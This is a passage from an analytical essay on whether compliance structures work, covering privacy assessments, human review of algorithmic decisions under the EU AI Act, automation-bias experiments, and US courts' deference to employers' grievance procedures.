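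The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out the first assessment in 2012, covering about six months. Google's management asserted in writing that it had set up the program and that its privacy controls were working well enough to give users reasonable protection. The accountants examined this statement against criteria specific to Google and agreed with it.

Accountants often work this way, and such an examination can include interviews and tests of individual controls. Its weakness is that the assessor starts from management's list of controls. If management lists 50, the assessor can find out whether those 50 operate as described. But if management overlooked a danger to users, or preferred to leave it out, the list has no control for it and the assessor has nothing to test. A conclusion that the program is effective therefore depends largely on the company's own description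 of what the program needs to do.

Google's privacy program received a favorable assessment for a period that included months when Google was placing advertising cookies, small files that track people across websites, in Apple's Safari browser. Google had told Safari users that it would not do this. In August 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle the FTC's charge that this misrepresentation violated the Buzz order, without admitting wrongdoing.

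One assessment can't show how often assessors miss such things, and nobody knows what Google would have done without the program. A fair test would need a measure of results that does not come from the company, like the one the employment researchers had.

### What 2,500 apps did with their users' data

For mobile apps, researchers can obtain such a measure by tracking where the data goes. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* (Zac, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) does this after a sudden change in the law. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the Union. Under the Privacy Shield, American companies could receive such data if they certified that they followed certain privacy principles. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, so an app that relied on it had to find another legal basis or stop sending the data.

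The researchers examined more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store. They compared what each privacy policy said about transfers abroad with the data flows they observed using tools from computer security research, and found that the two differed. The researchers concluded that the usual methods of legal research, which often rely on what companies report about themselves, may miss over 70 per cent of privacy violations.

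A developer may not know that an app's privacy policy is wrong. Many developers use software kits from the big platforms, and these kits collect and send data in ways that developers often don't understand, according to the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021). A lawyer can then write an honest policy based on what the developer believes, while the kit sends the data to another country. This is the gap between policy and practice that Bromley and Powell described.

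Consent screens illustrate the other gap in compliance structures, between means and ends. Small companies in Europe jointly offer automated panels where users record their choices for all the member companies at once. The Knight Institute essay argues that even if a panel passes on every choice accurately, users still can't change the basic terms on which companies process their data, or stop companies from inferring the facts they declined to share.

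The app study is strong evidence that a written policy is a poor measure of what a company does. Unlike Kalev and colleagues' study of workplaces, it did not follow apps before and after they adopted a policy, so it does not show that policies have no effect. Privacy policies might reduce illegal transfers somewhat and still misdescribe many of those that remain.

### What the effective structures had in common

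At least in employment, cost does not explain which compliance structures worked, so a company's spending on compliance is an unreliable guide to its results. Kalev and colleagues note that a diversity committee needs no extra staff or expensive consultants, while training can be quite costly.

Early enthusiasm doesn't explain it either, because programs worked no better among the first employers to adopt them, who might have been more sincere than those that copied them later. Workplaces with three or more programs had no clearly higher share of Black men in management than workplaces with none.

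The structures with the broadest effects gave particular people continuing responsibility for a result. A diversity officer or committee could check the number of women in management each year, ask why it had not changed, and propose changes to how the company promoted people. A trainer left after the session, and the managers who had attended went back to their production targets. A complaint handler had a continuing job, but it was to settle individual disputes, which the handler could do well for years while the share of minority managers fell.

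The responsible person also had a figure to watch that was hard to redefine. Companies could use the word "diversity" loosely in their brochures, but they had to report a count of employees by race and sex to the government. Google's assessors had no comparable figure for harm to users. Written goals also seem to have helped. In a study of 3,091 federal contractors, the economist Jonathan Leonard found that employers' goals for hiring women and Black workers had positive effects, although almost none of the employers reached them.

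Outside inspection probably also helped, given what followed compliance reviews, but most workplaces with committees or diversity staff probably never had a review. Inspection may therefore strengthen a responsible office, but the office may have some effect without it.

It is harder to tell how much power the office needs. The rules for federal contractors required that the affirmative action officer "must have the authority, resources, support of and access to top management", which is close to what Article 26 of the AI Act requires for human overseers. The survey recorded only whether a workplace had a plan, a committee or full-time staff. It counted a diversity manager who could block a promotion the same as one everybody ignored, so the average gains in the table combine the two.

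## How well human reviewers catch the errors of algorithms

Human oversight can fail in two ways. An organization can give its reviewer no real chance to intervene, as Jonas's bank does and as patients suing the American health insurer Cigna say it did with its doctors. Or it can give the reviewer time, information and authority, as in Emil's case, and still get decisions no better than the system's own. A loan reviewer who can overrule a score may do so in the wrong cases, just as a diversity manager who can block promotions may block the wrong ones.

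Jonas's bank could fix its problem by obeying Article 26, but Emil's bank already obeys it. If most people with Petra's powers perform like Emil, an organization can comply in good faith and still leave most of the errors in place. The best evidence on why reviewers don't use their powers comes from workplaces, while evidence on whether they use them well comes mostly from experiments, because researchers there know which outputs are wrong.

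### Polish job centres, 2014 to 2019

For five years, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a clerk interviewed the person at a computer, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. People in the third profile could apply for very little. They made up 33 per cent of the unemployed, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet and society research.

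In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centre staff called the software useless for their everyday work. Yet *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, finds that clerks who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. The paper traces this reluctance largely to the clerks' circumstances. It discusses an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, the role of managers, working conditions and differences in how responsible clerks felt for the decision.

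A clerk who considers a profile useless but leaves it in place doesn't trust the software too much, so automation bias is a poor explanation for the decision. *How Context Matters*, a later article on the same system, argues that earlier research focused on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their surroundings. It groups the influences on the clerks under policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Warning the clerks about automation bias would have done little to change most of these influences.

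Some clerks changed results without openly overruling them. GISWatch reports that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. They could presumably do this through the interview. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers, and a different answer could change the score.

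Such workarounds make the recorded override rate hard to interpret. Suppose clerks openly change 10 profiles in 1,000 and alter another 90 by choosing answers that produce the profile they want. The log would show an override rate of 1 per cent, although the clerks' judgment had altered 10 per cent of the results. Comparing the software's recommendations with the final decisions would expose Jonas's desk, but an inspector who did so would miss those 90 cases because the clerks had changed the recommendations themselves.

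The Polish research helps explain why people with the formal power to overrule a system may avoid using that power. It doesn't establish whether unemployed people would have received more suitable help if clerks had overruled the system more often, since a clerk who adjusts a profile to please an unemployed person may be either correcting a mistake or introducing one.

### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

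*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the right answers were known in advance. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

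| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the algorithm erred. These reviewers read mammograms professionally and had the authority to overrule the algorithm.

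The figures compare radiologists' performance with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. A product that is wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably not stay in use for long. But the problem can be harder to notice when errors are rarer. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the 40 mammograms correctly. If the product were wrong in only two of the 40 and the radiologist behaved the same way, that would rise to about 31. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see an improvement, although its staff were no better at catching the product's mistakes.

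Other medical experiments had similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound specialists, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In a pathology experiment, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led participants to accept its wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital might reasonably keep such an assistant while knowing that its pathologists are a weak check on it.

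A result from knee scans should be read with the same care. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI, cites a randomized crossover study by Wang and colleagues. In it, 40 clinicians looked for torn anterior cruciate ligaments on MRI scans, each working both with and without AI assistance, in random order. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of their errors when they had AI assistance. Bauer treats this as the kind of failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

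That percentage is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the AI raised or lowered their total number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians make 100 errors without AI. If they make 44 with it, 20 of them from following bad advice, automation bias accounts for 45.5 per cent of the errors, yet the total has fallen by more than half. If they make 110 with it, 50 of them from following bad advice, the share is the same but the total has risen. The real percentage does show that clinicians often failed to catch the AI's bad advice.

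### Recruiters and lenders who disregarded good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of human oversight in hiring and lending, two of the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The researchers, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

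To create a pool of applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. The same people played a game in which each received a small loan, saw it triple in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results. Their "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. These models strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Their "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

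Each professional then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Those with advice saw the model's grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

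These were fairly good conditions for oversight. No manager was counting how often the professionals overrode the output. They could interpret it, knew about a specific flaw in it and were free to disregard it, which covers much of the list in Article 14.

They often disregarded the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either model, and those who received advice earned no more than those who didn't.

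The advice still affected which applicants the professionals chose. Working alone, they favored women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared when the advice came from the fair model, but with the generic model they discriminated against both women and Italians.

A biased model can change which group is favoured even when people mostly ignore it, because it needs to change only a few choices. Suppose professionals working alone would pick the woman in 520 of 1,000 choices between a man and a woman. If the model persuades them to switch to the man in 50 of those cases, women get 470 places and men 530. An inspector checking the records would find hundreds of disagreements with the model and could easily take them as a sign that oversight was working.

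Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. They overrode the fair model partly to favor the kinds of applicants they already preferred. But their preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals gave reasons that would also apply at a loan desk. When their company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right, a problem Emil shares.

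Participants in this experiment had only a few euros at stake, and they saw a grid of six characteristics, which is much less information than a job application contains. Some questioned the choice of characteristics and how the AI presented its advice. Real recruiters might do better with fuller information, or worse with 300 applicants to review. The result most relevant to the AI Act is that professionals warned about a discriminatory model followed its advice as often as others followed a fair model's. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded in its summary of the research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

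### Green's argument from 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, had already argued that such results undermine the whole idea of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), he collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals, which take three approaches to giving people a role in government decisions made with algorithms.

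| What the policy calls for | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human is enough to escape the wording |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | Manuals for tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The usual ingredients of "meaningful" review seldom improve decisions |

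The argument that Green builds on this survey runs as follows:

1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms on the understanding that a person will protect the public from errors, bias and inflexibility.
2. People can't reliably provide that protection.
3. The faults of the algorithms therefore reach the public despite the person.
4. Officials and the public nevertheless feel safer, so they accept algorithms that they might otherwise have improved or rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the desk.
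5. Oversight policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems.

The 41 documents support only the opening claim, about what policies expect of people. Most of the argument depends on the claim about what people can do, which is based on other researchers' experiments and field studies.

Officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a match that was plainly wrong. Judges err in a different direction. In several American jurisdictions, they often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

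Green also examines what the stricter policies mean by "meaningful" review. They require reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, but judges already can. They also require reviewers to understand the algorithm, but in several experiments explanations didn't help people use its predictions well, and sometimes led them to trust wrong predictions more. Finally, reviewers must weigh all the relevant information, yet automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. In simulated court decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

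### Why a competent reviewer can make a good system worse

Organizations usually buy a system because it outperforms their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to check its work, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Green gives this as another reason to doubt human oversight, and engineers have discussed the problem since the 1980s as one of the "ironies of automation".

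In the loan example, the system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 60 are mistaken. Suppose a reviewer ignores the score, judges every application from scratch and is right nine times out of ten. She reverses 54 of the 60 mistaken refusals, but also 94 of the 940 correct ones. That leaves 6 mistaken refusals and adds 94 bad loans, a total of 100 errors, compared with 60 by the system alone.

If the system had made 200 mistakes, the same reviewer would have left 20 of them and added 80 bad loans, halving the total to 100. If it had made 100 mistakes, her review would not have changed the total, because the system would have been as accurate as she is. So the more accurate the system, the more selective its reviewer has to be to reduce errors. Petra gets the errors down to 30 because she reverses a refusal only when she finds something the score missed.

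If a regulator counts a mistaken refusal as twice as bad as a bad loan, adding the reviewer lowers the system's error score from 120 to 106, so her work becomes an improvement. Some of the disagreement about human oversight is about how to weigh different errors. Green counts judges' decisions to detain more defendants as harmful, while a judge who gave more weight to public safety might defend some of them.

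The arithmetic also suggests that people should be most useful as a check on bad systems, but Detroit's experience is a reason not to rely on that. The city's police chief acknowledged that its facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An officer who rejected every match would have been right in nearly every case, but a reviewer's accuracy only helps if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the system.

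### Does oversight make faulty systems respectable?

Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it concerns what governments would have done without oversight rules, though the examples lend it some support. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over sentences. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

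Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics attacked it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, all three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it, and so did the police chief. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, although people above them had chosen the system.

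These examples show that officials used human review as a defense, but not that Wisconsin or Austria would otherwise have given up their algorithms. The best support for the claim comes from laws such as the GDPR, under which a decision may be legal only because a person took part, so even an ineffective reviewer can make it legal to use a poor system. The AI Act gives less support, because it requires accuracy and good data as well as oversight, and meeting one requirement doesn't excuse a provider from the others. But a regulator with limited time might still check accuracy less closely if it believed reviewers were catching the errors.

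Green's criticism is also narrower than its title suggests. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The criticism therefore applies to Jonas, Petra and Emil, but much less to Baum and Laux's proposed independent overseer, who looks for patterns across many decisions.

### Where human review has helped

Some evidence in favor of oversight comes from Green's own paper. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts whether child welfare authorities will later remove a child from home, and its staff use the prediction when deciding which reports to investigate. The county defended the tool by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own discretion. Green cites this as an example of officials relying on human judgment to reassure the public. But Green also cites an evaluation that found staff were able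 to override many of the tool's errors, so the reassurance had at least some basis.

The order in which people work can also matter. Green cites two experiments, one run by Green and a colleague, in which prompting people to think for themselves improved the decisions they made with an algorithm. One way to do this is to ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's suggestion. At the loan desk, Petra would record her own view of an application before seeing the score, so the score could not shape her first reading of the file.

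Cordula Kupfer and colleagues found in *Check the box!* (2023) that the quality of hiring decisions depended on how intensively people verified the AI's suggestions. They concluded that organizations need to consider both working arrangements and technology to reduce automation bias. In a case study of credit lending, HIIG called human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. This is weaker evidence, because a case study of how lenders work can't measure how many mistakes an average reviewer would catch.

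These studies fit better with Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably than with the stronger claim that they can't do so at all. A law that requires a reviewer but nothing more can't ensure Allegheny's result rather than Detroit's. Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, and would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

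The favorable results also make it harder for an organization to blame poor review on human nature. If asking reviewers for a preliminary decision helps, a bank that shows them the score first has chosen a weaker form of review. It could do so in good faith and with a complete compliance file, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the order in which a reviewer sees information.

### Why "awareness" of automation bias is a weak duty

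Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other. The European Parliament had earlier pointed to experiments on over-reliance and called for appropriate training to overcome it, but the final text omits this explanation and requires only awareness.

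Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read this as a duty to notify and simply display a warning. Warnings didn't stop people from following bad advice in the experiments with chest X-rays or with recruiters and lenders. Those warnings were about a fault in the system, so a warning about the reviewer's own bias might work differently. But automation bias has also persisted after training.

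The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists link the bias to screen design, which the provider controls, but also to workload, tiredness, task complexity and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The bank controls most of those. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "competence", "training" and "support" that a deployer must ensure include help against it. A court could agree, but a bank's lawyer could argue that legislators would have written this duty down if they had wanted to impose it on deployers.

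Even a willing regulator would struggle to prove a breach, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely reveals a bias. If Jonas confirms one mistaken refusal, he may have trusted the score too much, misread a payslip or made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. Researchers detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating that for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions.

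Experts also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the promised minimum. A recruiter who lets the result stand may have deferred to the system, or she may have looked at the seven candidates and found the selection fair. EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's figure.

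In Jonas's case, the time stamps would be more useful as evidence that his bank had broken Article 26. A regulator that could choose between charges would probably do better to prove how he worked than what he was aware of.

Another weakness of Article 14's wording is that it names only over-reliance. A provider may therefore try to comply by designing a system that encourages people to disagree with it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that excessive correction can also harm the people subject to the decisions. In the experiment in Italy and Germany, the recruiters and lenders already departed from the fair model often enough to lose money, and sometimes did so to favor the applicants they liked. Encouraging them to disagree more could have made the results less accurate and less fair.

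Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of Article 14, which says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". They would require measures that actually reduce automation bias, and would treat its occurrence as possible evidence that a provider or deployer had failed. They also want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the required measures change as psychologists learn more. They think the best method might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They mention a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists, but a bank could complete it without finding out whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

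## How courts and the US privacy regulator came to accept procedures as evidence of compliance

A completed checklist protects a bank only if the judge or inspector who receives it doesn't ask how the reviewers work. For decades, American judges have had to choose whether to accept employers' grievance procedures as evidence of compliance or examine how they work in practice. Personnel managers recommended these procedures as legal protection before courts gave them much weight. By 1998 the Supreme Court had created a defense that relied partly on them.

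### Advice that came before the rulings

Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced the start of this history in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999) by comparing claims in the personnel literature with court opinions. Personnel writers assured employers that a grievance procedure would help them defeat discrimination claims, though courts had so far given that idea little support. The researchers called it a "rational myth", an idea about what works that spreads because it sounds sensible, whether or not anybody has tested it. As more employers adopted the procedures, judges became more willing to credit them, and the writers' claim became truer.

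The timing alone can't show that the advice changed the law. Lawyers try to predict what courts will value, and one who recommended a grievance procedure in the 1970s may have guessed right. But *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how employers' lawyers reassured clients that compliance structures would protect them, then made the same argument in court. Most federal judges had led organizations and represented large ones before their appointment, so a formal procedure probably looked to them like a sign of a well-run company.

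### What the Supreme Court objected to in 1986

In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*, Mechelle Vinson alleged that her branch manager at the bank, Sidney Taylor, had sexually abused her for years. She had never used the bank's grievance procedure. The bank argued that it was not liable because it had this procedure and an anti-discrimination policy, and she had not complained.

The Court refused to make this a general rule, though it called the procedure and her failure to use it plainly relevant. It also said that victims could be discouraged from coming forward because the bank's policy did not mention sexual harassment and the procedure apparently required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, in this case Taylor.

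An employer's lawyer could read this as a list of policy changes to make. Adding a paragraph on sexual harassment and naming a second person to receive complaints would be easy, and any judge could see both changes in the handbook. Victims would also need reason to believe that managers would act on a complaint, which is much harder to establish in a handbook.

Like employers, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, promoted procedures. It suggested to the Court a test for cases about a hostile working environment, based on whether the victim had a reasonably available way to complain and whether the employer responded reasonably. Judges who later gave weight to procedures may therefore have been following a regulator as well as employers' lawyers.

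### The defense that the Court created in 1998

The Court returned to the subject in two rulings on the same day in June 1998. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, a lifeguard sued over harassment by two supervisors. In *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, a saleswoman sued over a manager who had threatened her career but never carried out the threats. The Court held that employers are in principle liable when a supervisor harasses an employee. If the harassment ends in a tangible step such as dismissal or demotion, the employer can't defend itself by pointing to its procedures. In other cases it can escape liability by proving both of these things:

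- It took reasonable care to prevent sexual harassment and to correct it promptly.
- The employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities for prevention or correction that the employer provided, or to avoid harm in some other way.

The word "reasonable" lets judges ask whether a procedure works. Boca Raton lost because it had never distributed its policy to the lifeguards and had not assured them that they could bypass their supervisors when complaining. The Court did not strictly require a written policy.

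But the Court also said that an employee's unreasonable failure to use the employer's complaint procedure would normally be enough to prove the second element. An employer whose staff are afraid to complain could therefore do better in court than one whose staff use the procedure, if the judge considers their fear unreasonable.

In *Ellerth*, the Court described Title VII as designed to encourage anti-harassment policies and effective grievance mechanisms, though the statute requires neither. Edelman's theory predicts that courts will come to treat employers' response to a law as one of the law's aims. However, the Court did say "effective", so judges could not cite its wording as a reason to ignore whether a procedure worked.

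### How researchers coded 1,024 opinions

Edelman and colleagues drew a large random sample of opinions for *When Organizations Rule* because famous rulings can't show what ordinary judges do. They searched the legal database Westlaw for opinions under five federal civil rights statutes from 1965 through 1999. They found 34,578 from district courts, where trials take place, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They took every fiftieth opinion, which gave them 692 from district courts and 332 from circuit courts. If a selected opinion didn't decide the merits of a discrimination claim, they used the next one that did.

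Law students who had taken a course in employment discrimination law, and had at least 100 hours of training for the task, read each opinion. They looked for 45 types of organizational structure and recorded three things:

- Reference: the judge mentioned the structure.
- Relevance: the judge treated the structure as bearing on whether the employer had discriminated.
- Deference: the judge used the structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without really examining whether it was adequate.

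Edelman had already analyzed court opinions for the 1999 study. According to *Creative Confluence*, a memoir by some of her collaborators, she came to accept that legal doctrine required a far more complex coding scheme than she had planned.

Krieger and colleagues, who used the same sample, give an example of what counted as deference. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital*, a 1984 case against a Michigan hospital, the trial court had found race discrimination. The appeals court reversed, partly because the dismissed employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The appeals court also accepted the hospital's claim that it was reducing its workforce, without asking why he was the only person to lose his job.

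Judges can also call a structure adequate while describing facts that suggest otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), an employer used a formal rating system to choose whom to lay off. The employee gave examples of white colleagues the employer had treated better. The employer had also changed the system partway through and rated the employee much too low on one criterion. The court dismissed all of this as irrelevant. Judging inadequacy is more subjective, so two coders had to agree independently that the opinion contained strong evidence of it.

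The most blatant example is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, from 2000, a year after the sample ends. The employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and it did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The employee and several colleagues had been too afraid to complain. The court acknowledged the faults but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". The Supreme Court had criticized the same reporting rule in *Meritor* fourteen years earlier.

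An opinion did not count as deferential if the judge examined the structure at all, whatever the result. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. She won after the court found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, had not mentioned it to her until she complained, and would not have broken it by promoting her. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a teacher who alleged age discrimination lost after the court checked that the district had properly followed its disciplinary steps.

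### How deference changed over 35 years

In the 1970s and 1980s, district judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions. By 1999 the share was above 35 per cent. In the circuit courts, the share was zero before 1980 and rose to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. These figures are seven-year moving averages.

The change at the circuit courts is larger but less certain, because the average opinion in the sample dates from 1990 and relatively few come from before 1980. If only 20 of the 332 circuit opinions were that old, and circuit judges deferred in a tenth of their cases, a random sample of 20 would still contain no deference about 12 per cent of the time. District judges were already deferring at a substantial rate when the procedures were still spreading. Growing familiarity with the procedures may explain the later increase in the district courts, but it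 can't easily explain that early rate.

District courts may have changed earlier because they hear the employer's evidence first, while appeals judges work from the trial record. It could take some years for an idea that convinced trial judges to become common in appeals court decisions.

According to Edelman and colleagues, judges were most likely to defer when employees had little power and when the judges had to decide something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. In a disparate treatment case, for example, the judge must decide whether the employer intended to discriminate. Direct proof of intent is rare, so a judge may look for signs that the company is generally rational and fair, and a formal procedure is an easy sign to find.

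The rate that rose to about a third of opinions counts deference to any of the 45 structures. These include anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, but also employee handbooks, disciplinary systems and layoff plans. A judge who accepted a layoff plan without questioning it raised the rate as much as one who accepted an anti-harassment policy. The structures most like the bank's oversight file are those set up specifically to comply with discrimination law, and the share of opinions that deferred to them is presumably smaller than a third.

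### Whether deference changed who won

Krieger and colleagues then compared deference with the results of the cases, using a statistical model to account for other influences, including the year, the type of claim, the employee's race and sex, and the judge's politics. Employees won at least part of what they wanted in 43 per cent of opinions. The table shows how the model implies an employee's chance of doing so would change from that starting point under each of three ways a judge might treat one structure.

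| Judge's treatment of one structure | Effect on the employee's odds | Resulting chance of winning something |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to it | Multiplied by 0.33 | 20% |
| Examines it and finds it adequate | Multiplied by 0.30 | 19% |
| Examines it and finds it inadequate | Multiplied by about 69 | 98% |

Employers whose procedures the judge never examined did nearly as well as those whose procedures the judge examined and found adequate. The average opinion contained 0.40 structures that the judge deferred to without real scrutiny, 0.22 that the judge examined and found adequate, and 0.20 that the judge examined and found inadequate. Judges therefore deferred to about half of these structures and found nearly half of the rest inadequate.

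Judges are more likely to examine a structure when the employee's lawyer brings evidence against it. The unexamined structures may therefore have been better on average, so it doesn't follow that nearly half of them would have failed too.

The pattern held when Krieger and colleagues accounted for judges' politics and when they compared opinions by the same judge, so it was not explained by conservative judges citing procedures as an excuse to rule for employers. The link was stronger for liberal judges. The researchers estimate that when a fairly liberal judge deferred to one structure, the employee's odds of winning were about a fifth of what they were otherwise, compared with about half for an equally conservative judge. Liberal judges generally favored employees more, but this difference disappeared as they deferred to more structures. The researchers suggest that liberal judges may be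 more impressed by procedures that look like due process.

None of this shows that deference caused employers to win. A judge may decide against an employee for other reasons and mention the procedure when writing up the decision. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't settle this, but they offer a test. The Supreme Court prohibits judges from drawing inferences against the employee when an employer asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge trying to justify a pro-employer decision would therefore be unlikely to rely on such an inference. Yet among 450 of these rulings in disparate treatment cases, the link between deference and employer victories was about as strong as in the full sample. The researchers conclude that judges probably didn't realize they were drawing an inference.

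This argument is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that judges knowingly obeyed a rule that, in the researchers' own view, judges often broke without noticing. A judge who had already made up her mind could also have missed the problem.

Psychological research independently supports the unconscious explanation. Experiments show that judges use mental shortcuts much as other people do, especially under time pressure. In experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues in 2013, which Krieger and colleagues cite, white people and men read descriptions of invented organizations. They considered an organization fairer to minorities and women if it had diversity structures, even when other facts showed that it had disadvantaged those groups.

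Krieger and colleagues argue that the direction of causation matters little, because other employers learn from published opinions combining deference with employer victories that ineffective procedures will protect them. That is true of employers who read the opinions, but the direction matters to the employee, since persuading a judge to examine the procedure would not help her if the judge had already decided to reject her claim on other grounds.

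### Whether judges were just applying the law

Harassment doctrine can't account for most of the deference judges showed to employers' procedures. Doctrine can make a procedure relevant, so a judge who relies on one is not necessarily deferring to the employer. *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, for example, created a defense that required judges in harassment cases to consider what the employer had done to prevent and correct harassment. But those rulings came only eighteen months before the end of a 35-year sample of opinions, and 15 per cent of the opinions involved a hostile working environment. Judges were more likely to defer in disparate treatment cases, where the Supreme Court had created no such defense.

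The burden of proof is a better explanation of the same kind. An employee who alleges intentional discrimination must usually show that the employer's stated reason is false or a cover for discrimination. If the employer says it followed its disciplinary policy and the employee's lawyer offers no evidence that the policy is defective, the judge may see no reason to investigate. The coders could still record deference in that opinion, although the judge was following the ordinary practice of leaving each side to present its own evidence. This may partly explain why employees with little clout met more deference, since they could less easily pay a lawyer to investigate.

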